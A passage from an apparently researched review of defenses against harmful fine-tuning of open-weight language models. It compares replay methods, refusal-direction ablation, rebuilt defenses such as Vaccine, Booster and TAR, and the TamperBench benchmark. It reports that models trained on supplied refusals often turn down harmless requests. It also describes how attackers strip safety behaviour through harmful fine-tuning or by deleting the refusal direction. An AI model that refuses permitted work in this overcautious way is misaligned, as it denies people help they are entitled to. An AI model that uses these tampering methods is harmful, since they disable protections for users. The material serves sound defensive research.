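| Output matching | 18.1 / 7.9 | 74.9 / 4.5 | 82.4 / 17.2 |
| Both | 60.5 / 17.3 | 72.3 / 10.5 | 78.6 / 16.8 |

The paper's headline figures compare fine-tuned Mistral with the original model. With supplied answers, the harmful-response rate was 51.1 points lower than the original's, and the refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard was 53.4 points higher. With output matching, the two rates changed by only 5.4 and 5.1 points. The safety-preservation gains are larger, at 68.6 points for supplied answers and 22.9 for output matching, because they are measured against undefended fine-tuning.

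On the other two models, the gains were nearly equal, at 37.1 and 33.4 points on Llama and 14.2 and 13.3 on Gemma. Output matching returns a model to roughly where it started, and these two models originally refused almost every HarmBench prompt. Gemma's rates of 1.2% and 2.1% are three and five answers out of 240, so that run provides almost no evidence about which method prevents more harm. The difference in over-refusal appeared on all three models. On XSTest, supplied answers led them to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests, while output matching kept them within about three points of their original rates.

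Output matching seems to add few unnecessary refusals partly because the paper counts the increase from the original model. The paper measures the safety gain from undefended fine-tuning, and compared with that baseline, output matching raised Llama's refusals on OR-Bench-hard by 64 points, from 11.1% to 74.9%. Undefended fine-tuning had removed most of Llama's excessive caution along with its safety, and output matching preserved both.

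An earlier test of output matching gave a much lower harmful-response rate on another version of Mistral 7B. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) reported a rate of 7.1% after training on school math problems, compared with 83.7% without a defense. But they had first safety-trained the model on 10,000 WildJailbreak examples, so it was matching the outputs of a safer model. Their tasks, prompts and judge also differed. The two studies are consistent if output matching preserves the starting model's behavior, in which case the harmful-response rate on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another.

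Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also report that the effects of the two ingredients are not additive. With both, the harmful-response rate was higher than the sum of the separate effects would predict, by 29.0 points on Mistral and 33.6 on Llama. Most of this is a floor effect, since a rate cannot fall below zero. Adding the two gains on Mistral would give a rate of 69.6 − 68.6 − 22.9 = −21.9%, so at least 21.9 of the 29.0 points were unavoidable, as were 32.2 of Llama's 33.6. The XSTest result is more informative because no such limit applies there. With both ingredients, refusals on each model were about 16 points lower than the separate effects would add up to, so output matching did curb the over-refusal that supplied answers cause.

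### Seeds matter less than task order

These are the results for the order that the team ran with three seeds (code, then summaries, then science questions), in percent, with standard deviations over seeds:

| | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, OR-Bench-hard refusals | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, OR-Bench-hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 5.9 ± 1.3 | 41.0 ± 2.5 | 10.9 ± 1.9 |
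| Supplied answers | 1.1 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 3.8 | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 83.8 ± 4.7 |
| Output matching | 45.4 ± 1.8 | 18.5 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 2.2 | 72.5 ± 4.6 |

Three seeds are enough to establish the gains and the contrast on Mistral because the gaps are so large, but they are too few to rank supplied answers against the combination on Llama, where the two differed by 0.2 points over the three orders.

Changing the task order had a much larger effect than changing the seed. Across three orders with one seed, the undefended rate had a standard deviation of 10.1 points on Mistral and 16.8 on Llama. Science questions did the most damage when they came last. On Llama, they raised the rate to only 10.4% as the first task, but the rate averaged 47.7% when they came last.

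The gain from using both ingredients ranged from 50 to 70 points on Mistral and from 18 to 51 on Llama, depending on the order. The defended models hardly varied, with rates of 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. On Gemma, the rate was between 5.8% and 15.4% without a defense and between 1.7% and 2.5% with one. The gain was positive in all 18 combinations of model and order, but two teams that each tried a single order on Llama could have reported gains that differed by a factor of almost three. Only one of the six orders has more than one seed in all four conditions, so it is unknown whether the seed matters more in the other five.

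### A low harmful-response rate can hide refusals of harmless requests

Scores on the user's tasks did not reveal the over-refusal. Mistral's average code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions. With supplied answers, the model refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. A paper that reported only harmful answers and task scores would have missed this and presented supplied answers as a nearly perfect defense.

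The Mistral version trained on supplied answers became far too cautious, but a rough calculation indicates that it did learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It answered 33.6% of the OR-Bench-hard requests, compared with 87.0% for the original Mistral, or 39% as many. If it had simply refused indiscriminately, its harmful-response rate would have fallen by the same proportion, from 52.1% to about 20%, but it fell to 1.0%.

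Other training data can fail this check. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama 3 8B on jailbreak prompts that had sometimes worked on it, paired with its own safe replies. The harmful-response rate on new jailbreak prompts fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But refusals of harmless prompts written in the same style rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusals of ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. If the model had refused prompts in that style without distinguishing harmful from harmless ones, the harmful-response rate would have fallen to 2.4%, close to the observed 2.1%.

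Gupta and colleagues then added an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts with helpful answers. The harmful-response rate was higher, at 5.1%, but the model refused only 49.0% of the harmless prompts in that style. Indiscriminate refusal at that rate would have given a harmful-response rate of 7.6%, so this model was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though it gave more harmful responses.

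Replay involves the same trade-off. On Mistral with both ingredients, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replaced 100 of the 350 refusals with harmless examples and tested two orders. In the first, refusals on OR-Bench-hard fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while the harmful-response rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the second, refusals fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while the harmful-response rate rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. The type of harmless example matters as well as the number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples modeled on the wording that sets off refusals gave a better balance than about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca.

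### Similar behavior, different mechanisms

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also looked inside the models. They recorded the activations of one layer on 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts and subtracted the averages:

r = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

Researchers call r the refusal direction. Earlier work on 13 open models had found that deleting it nearly eliminated refusals of harmful prompts. To delete it, one replaces every activation x with

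x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The team measured how similar each fine-tuned model's direction was to the original's, with 1 meaning identical. They also measured what share of refusals disappeared when they deleted the model's own direction, using 60 harmful prompts that had played no part in calculating it.

| | Mistral, similarity | Mistral, refusals lost | Llama, similarity | Llama, refusals lost |
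|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 42% | 1 | 69% |
| No defense | 0.737 | −29% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Supplied answers | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Output matching | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

(The negative value means that refusals increased. Undefended Mistral refused only about nine of the 60 prompts, so a change of two or three prompts produces a large percentage.)

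Keeping the original direction was a poor predictor of safety. On Mistral, the direction moved about equally far with no defense and with supplied answers, but the harmful-response rate was 69.6% with no defense and 1.0% with supplied answers.

The models also differed in how much their refusals depended on the direction. On Llama, deleting it removed about four of 60 refusals after training on supplied answers and 42 of 59 after output matching, and the other two seeds gave nearly the same percentages. On Mistral, the corresponding losses were about 11 of 59 and 13 of 42, a much smaller difference. Gemma resembled Llama, with losses of 15% and 59%. But compared with output matching alone, combining the two methods made Gemma slightly more dependent on the direction and Llama less dependent.

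A harmful-response rate measures only what a model writes. Different internal processes can produce the same refusals on the same prompts, and the difference may appear only when something interferes with one of those processes. Llama's rate is low with both supplied answers (1.2%) and output matching (4.9%), but someone with the weights who deleted the refusal direction would remove most of the output-matching model's refusals and hardly any of the supplied-answer model's. For the same reason, low rates on both Mistral and Llama do not mean that a method for protecting the refusal direction would work equally well on both.

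The experiment does not show what Llama's refusals depend on after training with supplied answers, because the team deleted only one direction, taken from one layer, and another direction or layer could be responsible. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that models trained on refusals with more varied opening words depended less on a single direction. If WildJailbreak's refusals are more varied in this way than Llama's own, that could explain the 6%, but nobody has tested this on these models.

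### One replay set and one judge

All of the replay results come from one collection of safety examples, and other collections can have the opposite effect. Two teams mixed public safety data into harmless training tasks. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, made it 10% of the training data, ran each experiment three times and averaged over five tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, added one safety example per 100 task examples and averaged over seven tasks. These are their harmful-response rates:

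| Safety data | Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Fang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 45.5% | 20.2% | 78.8% |
| Aegis | 3.6% | 12.8% | 7.5% | 37.8% |
| BeaverTails | 31.6% | 43.4% | 59.2% | 88.3% |

Both teams found that Aegis examples helped both models, but BeaverTails examples made Llama several times more harmful. They attribute this to low-quality examples in BeaverTails. When the DataRx team chose BeaverTails examples whose answers refused more firmly than the model's own, Llama's rate was 13.7%. Part of that improvement probably came from the simpler step of considering only examples in which the answer was a refusal.

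The two teams also found that the most useful examples are requests the model currently handles badly. On Llama, Fang and colleagues got a rate of 0.6% when they rewrote the model's unsafe answers as safe ones and replayed them, and 5.0% when they left those examples out. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's filter excluded such requests, so a different selection might have produced different gains. They also used a fixed 500 examples, about 9% of the data for each task. In the GR-SAP experiments, increasing the share of replayed examples from 10% to 30% raised Llama's rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 0.9% to 8.1% after math training, so more replay is not always safer.

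Changing the replay set may affect the contrast between the two ingredients less than it affects the sizes of the gains, because the contrast follows from what each part of the loss rewards. But output matching relies on the same 500 examples, and no one has repeated the two-by-two comparison with another set.

A single classifier, trained for HarmBench, labeled all the harmful answers, and another model, WildGuard, labeled the refusals of harmless requests. No human checked a sample of either model's labels. The ranking on Mistral held on three other sets of harmful prompts, where the rates were 0% to 2.0% with supplied answers and 30.3% to 39.0% with output matching, but the same classifier judged those too. Only very large classifier errors could explain a gap of that size. However, output matching beat the original Mistral by only 5.4 points, or 13 answers out of 240, and mislabeling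 a few percent of the answers could create or hide such a difference.

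## Six defenses rebuilt on four chat models

Replay cannot protect a model that other people download and fine-tune as they like, so developers of such models need alignment-stage defenses like RepNoise and TAR. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six other such defenses on four chat models, then trained each model on harmful data for much longer than in most of the original tests. The models were Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-beta, which Hugging Face made from Mistral 7B.

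### What the six defenses do

Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning all train a model to keep its behavior when something disturbs it. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (VAA; Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) disturbs the weights instead. It first uses a trial fine-tuning to find which safety examples a model forgets, then trains mostly on whichever group, forgotten or remembered, the model currently handles worse. SAM-unlearning, from *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), makes a model forget selected material in a way that should survive small changes to the weights.

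All three look for weights θ that minimize the worst error within a size limit:

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ, δ) ]

Here δ is the disturbance, ρ is its maximum size and L is the error on the safety or unlearning examples. An attacker's fine-tuning can move the model further than ρ.

Booster and CTRAP rehearse an attack. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, add a penalty to ordinary safety training:

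λ · [h(w) − h(w − α·g)]

In this formula, h is the model's error on harmful answers, g is the gradient of h scaled to length 1, α is the size of the rehearsed step and λ is the strength of the penalty. The bracket measures how much one step of harmful training would help an attacker, and Booster keeps it small. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also rehearses a harmful step, but trains the model to respond to ordinary conversation after that step by repeating the word "error". Harmful fine-tuning should then ruin the model for the attacker too.

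*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make an attack destroy the model, but without simulating the attack during training. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something unrelated, such as how to make coffee. Harmful fine-tuning has to make these fluent answers less likely, which should damage the model's general ability.

### Results on the four models

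Zloczower and colleagues rebuilt six defenses on each of four chat models, giving 24 defended models. They fine-tuned each model separately at three learning rates, making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples each time. That gave 72 defended runs, plus 12 runs of the undefended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 new harmful prompts. They also measured accuracy, which they call capability, on 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

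All 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than they began with. The StrongREJECT score, which ranges from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. In most runs, the rise came during the first pass over the data, as it did for the undefended models.

These rises don't measure safety-preservation gains, because a defended model that starts near zero can hardly become safer and may still end well below the undefended model. The final scores on Llama-3.1 are stronger evidence. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the gains were between 0.001 and 0.013. With 1,000 prompts, the sampling error of such a gap is at most about ±0.044. None of the six gains is therefore measurable, and none of the defenses could have had a large effect in those runs. Better results at lower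 learning rates would not be very reassuring, since an attacker can choose the rate.

Results on the other models varied more. These are four of the runs at the highest learning rate:

| Defense and model | Final harmfulness | Capability before the attack | Capability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241, after a peak of 0.363 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
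| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine became more capable as it became more harmful, probably because the defense had lowered its accuracy and the attack reversed that loss too. CTRAP's trap did not work on Zephyr. The model lost some accuracy, but its StrongREJECT score of 0.521 means many of its harmful answers were still specific and convincing.

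The undefended models are the original chat models, while the defended ones received extra training, which included refusals for most of these defenses. This difference matters most for Zephyr. Before any attack, undefended Zephyr was more harmful than most of its defended versions, and ordinary refusal training might have reduced its harmfulness as much. The original papers on Vaccine, VAA, Booster and CTRAP avoid this problem by comparing each defense with a model that had ordinary safety training.

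### Why VAA's Zephyr stayed harmless

VAA on Zephyr is the only clear exception to the general failure. Its StrongREJECT score stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate, whereas CTRAP's version of the same model reached 0.521. But VAA's Zephyr scored only 0.425 on capability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the original model. The sampling error of that difference is about 0.06, which is too small to explain the loss. Guessing would score about 0.25 on three of the four capability tests and somewhat more on TruthfulQA, where several options can be right, so the defended model had lost well over half of its advantage over guessing.

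A damaged model can get a low StrongREJECT score because it writes nothing useful. This probably happened to Qwen3 with VAA. Its harmfulness fell from 0.363 to 0.241 late in the attack, and its capability ended at 0.255, which is no better than guessing.

But low capability alone does not explain the Zephyr result. Vaccine's Llama-2 started at 0.451 and VAA's Qwen3 at 0.455, barely higher than Zephyr's 0.425, and both learned to give far more harmful answers, so VAA may have given Zephyr some real resistance. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an unreliable measure of whether a model can still write, as the TAR checkpoints showed.

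Fine-tuning the defended Zephyr on a harmless task would help show whether the defense protects the model or just damages its ability to learn. In the original tests by Chen and colleagues, Llama models with and without VAA both learned to classify movie reviews with 91.0% accuracy. If the defended Zephyr could not learn such a task, its resistance to harmful data would be little evidence of protection. Reading its answers to harmless questions would take even less effort. Zloczower and colleagues report neither check, though they point out the lower capability and warn that a longer attack might still succeed.

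On current evidence, damage to the model explains at least part of the result. Even if VAA did protect Zephyr, few developers would release a model that had lost 36% of its accuracy.

### What 72 runs without repeats can show

The team used seed 42 to train all 24 defended models and to run every attack, and every attack presented the examples in the same order. For each combination of defense and model, the team attacked a single defended model at three learning rates. VAA's low scores on Zephyr therefore come from one training run of VAA. RepNoise worked with some seeds and failed with others, so another run of VAA might produce a very different defended Zephyr.

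This limits what the experiment can say about transfer in particular. The final harmfulness of defense i on model j can be written as

μ + dᵢ + mⱼ + tᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall average, dᵢ is how much worse than average the defense is, and mⱼ is how much more harmful than average the model becomes. The term tᵢⱼ is what remains when a defense does unusually well or badly on a particular model, and eᵢⱼ is the luck of the training run. With one defended model per combination, the data give only the sum of t and e. VAA on Zephyr could be a large t or a large e. Building every defended model twice, with different seeds, would make it possible to estimate them separately.

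The general result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any one combination, but it is based on only 24 trained defenses. None of them ended as safe as it began. If they were independent draws from a larger population of defended models, this finding would be compatible with up to 12% of that population ending as safe as it began. Treating all 72 runs as independent would wrongly lower this limit to 4%.

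In an earlier version of the paper, the team repeated the attack on each defense with three seeds, using shared data and the settings from that defense's original paper. The seeds seem to have varied only the attack, since the team downloaded the SAM-unlearning model rather than training it. The next table gives the increase in the harmful-response rate for the other five defenses, in percentage points, with standard deviations over seeds. Each row uses a different attack, so numbers can be compared across a row but not down a column.

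| Defense | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | −0.2 ± 0.0 | 2.5 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 3.5 |
| VAA | 56.5 ± 1.2 | 43.9 ± 1.8 | 68.4 ± 0.7 |
| Booster | 15.7 ± 1.0 | 10.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 1.2 |
| CTRAP | 2.9 ± 1.5 | 2.0 ± 1.8 | 7.5 ± 0.8 |
| SDD | 57.0 ± 0.8 | 68.9 ± 1.3 | 78.5 ± 1.4 |

The standard deviation pooled over the 15 combinations is about 2 points, so random variation between attack runs cannot explain why Vaccine worked on two models but failed on the third, Llama-3.1. A bad training run of the defense on that model could still explain it.

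All five defenses did worst on Llama-3.1, the same model on which the later experiment found no measurable gain. Vaccine worked on Llama-2, which belongs to the same family, so success on one Llama model is weak evidence about the next generation. The table has no undefended models, however, so Llama-3.1 may simply pick up harmful behavior faster than the others, with or without a defense.

SDD's results are also evidence against its proposed mechanism, in which a loss of general ability is supposed to stop the attacker. Its harmful-response rate rose by 57 to 79 points, while average accuracy on the general tests changed by less than 2 points on every model.

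### Could bad tuning explain the failures?

A defense that fails on a new model may only have had the wrong settings there, since some of these methods are extremely sensitive to them. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues report a harmful-response rate of 8.3% on Llama 2 when the rehearsed step has a size of 0.1, and 72.4% when it is 0.5. The second rate is more than twice the 31.8% they report for ordinary safety training, which has no rehearsed step. CTRAP's results also vary with its settings, but over a smaller range. Yi and colleagues measured 2.2% at the default settings and between 6.0% and 12.2% at every other value they tried for its two main settings.

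For the 72 runs, the team chose settings for Vaccine, VAA, SDD and SAM-unlearning by trying several and scoring each on a mix of harmfulness and capability. It is unclear from the paper whether each model had its own search, or whether harmfulness was measured before or after a trial attack. If it was measured before, the search favored models that refuse well at release, which may not be the ones that resist fine-tuning. For Booster and CTRAP, the team used the last checkpoint saved before training stopped. In the earlier version of the paper, the team had mostly used each defense's published settings unchanged across models.

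The objection is strongest for SAM-unlearning. Its developers had used it to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to suppress harmful answers in general. On Zephyr, the adapted version was more harmful than the other defended versions even before the attack, so the adaptation had apparently already gone wrong. Its failure there is therefore almost no evidence against the original method.

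The results for VAA and SDD are less clear. Both defenses failed badly in the earlier version under the attacks from their own papers, which could mean that the published gains do not reproduce or that the rebuilt defenses were poor copies. The measurements also differed. VAA's harmful-response rate on Llama-2 rose by 56.5 points, but in the original experiment on movie reviews even the undefended Llama reached only 32.9%. The new set-up must therefore have produced or counted more harmful answers for reasons unrelated to VAA. Chen and colleagues had also shown some transfer between models, with VAA lowering the rate from 33.1% to 22.1% on Qwen2.5-7B even though they had identified the easily forgotten examples on a Llama model. They never tested VAA on Zephyr.

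Poor tuning is a much weaker explanation for CTRAP's failure. In the earlier version, the harmful-response rate of Llama-3.1 with CTRAP rose by only 7.5 points under the original kind of attack, so the rebuilt defense seemed to work. Under the longer attack with purely harmful data, the defended model ended level with the undefended one. Vaccine on Llama-2 followed the same pattern. Its harmful-response rate did not increase under its own attack, but its final StrongREJECT score was 0.393 under the longer one. The team may have rebuilt both defenses between the two versions, so the two attacks may not have been tested on the same trained models.

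The CTRAP paper contains independent evidence that protection wears off as harmful data accumulates. These are harmful-response rates on Gemma 2 9B after fine-tuning on purely harmful data:

| Harmful examples | No defense | Booster | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 22.6% | 16.4% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 43.8% | 47.1% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 58.2% | 60.8% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 65.5% | 66.9% | 11.3% |

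Booster's gain disappears by 300 examples. Tiansheng Huang, who led the work on Booster, also co-wrote the CTRAP paper, so careless tuning by a rival is an unlikely explanation. CTRAP still had a gain of 54 points at 500 examples, but its rate had begun to rise, and the later attack used 18 times as many examples.

The original papers on VAA, Booster and CTRAP therefore made narrower claims than the 72 runs tested. The standard tests for VAA and Booster used about 100 harmful examples among 1,000. A company that screens its customers' data might face attacks of that size, while someone who has downloaded the weights can train on as many harmful examples as they like. The new results do not show that these defenses fail against the smaller attacks.

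A defense that fails on a new model because of bad tuning is still a problem for developers who want to use it. If the published settings work only on the original model, each new user has to search for others and test them with trial attacks, because a model's refusals at release do not show how long they will last. A rebuilt defense should first reproduce its published gain on the original model under the original attack. If it then fails on another model after a comparable search for settings, that is good evidence that the method itself does not transfer.

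## Benchmark suites that compare many defenses at once

A team that rebuilds several defenses also chooses the attack, the settings, the test prompts and the judge, and another team would choose differently. A benchmark suite puts these choices into shared code, so anyone can run the same test on another defense or model. SafeTuneBed, TamperBench, TamperTest and SafeTune are four such suites from 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within one suite are much fairer than comparisons between papers. But the suites cover different kinds of defense, and their published results give little or no information on how much a score would change if someone retrained the model.

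### SafeTuneBed

In *SafeTuneBed*, Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) compared the test conditions for 24 recent defenses. More than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other team used. The toolkit built in response accepts defenses from all three stages and supplies seven training tasks, including Alpaca, school math and dialogue summaries, each in a harmless version and in versions with some harmful examples mixed in. It tests every model on AdvBench and the prompts from Qi and colleagues (2023), and also measures general knowledge and chat quality.

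The published demonstration is much narrower than the toolkit. It tests only plain LoRA, Vaccine and Lisa on one model, Llama-2-7B-chat, so it does not show whether gains transfer to other models. It does show that whether a defense improves or worsens safety can depend on the training data. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful examples, 18.6% of the answers from the model with Lisa contained no refusal phrase, compared with 38.5% for both plain LoRA and Vaccine. After training on harmless data, Lisa's rate reached 39% on one task, while the other two methods stayed between 12% and 25% on every task.

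Hossain and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds but do not discuss how much they varied between seeds. Their refusal check is also crude because its list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer containing either one counts as safe.

### How TamperBench searches for the worst result

SafeTuneBed was an early version of TamperBench, which a larger team presented at the data-mining conference KDD in 2026. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that anyone can download, so its experiments test only alignment-stage defenses. They exclude SafeLoRA, SaLoRA, AsFT, SafeGrad, Lisa, replay and most other methods that protect particular layers or directions in the weights during fine-tuning.

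The main experiment covers 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen are ordinary Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models, and five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams released with a defense built in. The suite modifies each model in nine ways. Two are full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmless text from books. The other seven simulate an attacker: full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful data, training on harmful data in French, three variants that combine harmful data with jailbreak-style wording, and a method that disturbs the model's internal representation of a prompt without changing any weights.

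For almost every pair of model and modification, the suite follows the same procedure:

1. Train the model 40 times with different settings, using the earlier results to choose the next settings.
2. Give each trained model a StrongREJECT score for harmfulness, and measure its general ability on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question.
3. Discard every run that lost more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro accuracy.
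4. Report the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining runs.

The team searched over settings for every modification except the one that leaves the weights unchanged. For that one, it used a single published setting because each run takes seven to eight times the resources of a fine-tuning run. The modification's lower scores on the larger models may therefore partly reflect the lack of a search.

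The ability limit excludes models that comply with every request but can no longer give useful answers. Without the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning answered only 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, down from 59%. The limit is hard to apply precisely, so some runs will pass or fail by luck. For a model that starts at 45%, a 10% loss is 4.5 percentage points, and the sampling error of one score on 560 questions is about 4.1 points.

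Each of the 21 models had at least one modification that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 over the malicious modifications.

### Opposite patterns in Qwen3 and Llama 3

TamperBench also compares base models with their post-trained versions, which are tuned to follow instructions. Post-training usually includes safety training, so one might expect it to leave some resistance to malicious modification. The next table gives the average StrongREJECT score after such modification.

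| Model | Base | Post-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

These scores come from the suite's second judge, a small Gemma model trained to imitate StrongREJECT ratings. The main judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher scores overall, but the pattern was the same. Post-training appears to make Qwen3 models harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models easier, so a team that tested only one of these families would reach a conclusion that doesn't hold for the other.

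Much of the difference seems to come from how well the models write, which also affects their StrongREJECT scores. After tampering, the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B refused equally often, but the post-trained version gave slightly more specific and convincing answers. Hossain and colleagues also read ten answers from several models. After harmful LoRA training, the post-trained Llama 3 8B replied directly to all ten prompts, while in three cases the base version continued the text of the prompt instead of answering. The post-trained Qwen3 4B refused more often than the base version (15% against 9%) and wrote less specific answers.

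Comparing models of different sizes can be misleading in the same way. The smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 with the main judge and the largest scored 0.84, although they refused about equally often. The smaller model scored lower because it was less capable of giving harmful answers, not because it was better protected.

The contrast between the families is suggestive but rests on few independent observations. If the direction of each difference were a coin toss, all three Llama pairs would agree one time in four, and all four Qwen pairs one time in eight. Models in one family also share training data and methods, so they are likely to agree for reasons unrelated to post-training in general. At 8 billion parameters, both differences are only 0.03.

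The team ran a preliminary test on two larger models, using 30 trials instead of 40 and a much smaller set of harmful examples. After harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. With one jailbreak variant, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89. Larger models are evidently no safer from tampering. Both large models were undefended, so the test does not show whether any defense keeps its gain at that size.

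### Seven rebuilt defenses

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven alignment-stage defenses and applied each to Llama-3-8B (a base model), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Booster, SDD and TAR are described earlier. T-Vaccine is a version of Vaccine that disturbs only the layers most relevant to safety. CRL trains a model to represent all harmful prompts alike, which should keep it from giving detailed answers to any of them. CTRL rewrites training examples into safe text that is more predictable to the model. RSN-Tune selects neurons that respond to harmful requests but matter little for other tasks, and updates only those neurons to train the model to refuse.

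A rebuilt defense that fails may simply be a bad copy, so the team checked each one first:

| Defense | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Booster | On Llama 2 7B, it lowered the StrongREJECT score after an attack from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the StrongREJECT score after an attack from 0.58 to 0.37 |
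| RSN-Tune | No gain, with either the rebuilt version or the original code |
| SDD | It protected against training on ten harmful examples |
| T-Vaccine | On Llama 2 7B, 7% of answers were harmful; its developers had reported 15% |
| TAR | On Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average score over five attacks from 0.760 to 0.717 |

The CRL check used jailbreak prompts without any fine-tuning, so it shows that the code has an effect but not that it reproduces a safety-preservation gain. The RSN-Tune result casts more doubt on the original paper, because RSN-Tune should protect a model against harmless fine-tuning and TamperBench found no benefit even with the developers' own code. TamperBench gives no figures for that test, so it is unclear how large a benefit it could have missed.

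In the full test, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD all ended within 0.04 of the undefended model on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. Zloczower and colleagues rebuilt six defenses, including Booster and SDD, and their versions of these two also ended almost level with the undefended model on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate. Two separate teams have therefore found that Booster and SDD give recent Llama models little or no protection under strong attacks.

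CTRL and T-Vaccine made the Llama models much less capable without making them safe. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 38–46% to 7–9%, no better than guessing among ten options, and the average harmfulness score after tampering was still at least 0.70. The damage had different causes. CTRL's Llama model kept repeating an answer from the examples in the test prompt, but so did a model that the team trained on the same data without CTRL's rewriting, so the data or training settings probably caused the problem rather than the idea behind the defense. T-Vaccine's model often copied an example, stopped early or refused harmless questions. Its developers might not have noticed this because they had measured ability only after users fine-tuned the model for a task.

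The 10% limit on ability loss does not serve its purpose for models with low accuracy before the attack, because the suite measures the loss relative to each model's own starting accuracy. A model that starts at 8% can pass with 7.2%. The reported maximum may therefore come from a model that gives harmful answers but is of little use to an attacker.

The released TAR model, one of the five defended versions in the main experiment, had a similar problem. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. 22% of its answers lacked the required answer letter. When a language model read the answers and gave credit for correct ones without a letter, the score rose only to 24%, so missing letters did not explain most of the loss.

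### Tuned defenses against a weaker attack

These results do not show whether the defenses failed because the attack was much stronger than the ones they were designed for, or because the default settings did not suit the new models. TamperBench includes a second experiment that weakens the attack and tunes the defense for each model. Only 2% of the training data is harmful, and training lasts at most 64 steps. For each model, the team first searched for the attack settings that did the most damage to the undefended model. They then tried 30 defense settings against that attack and kept the one that left the model least harmful. Finally, they searched again for the most damaging attack settings, this time against the tuned defense.

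They did this for Booster and for a simplified version of TAR that rehearses attacks of one step instead of 64. These are the reported StrongREJECT scores after the weaker attack:

| Defense | Model | Without defense | With tuned defense | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
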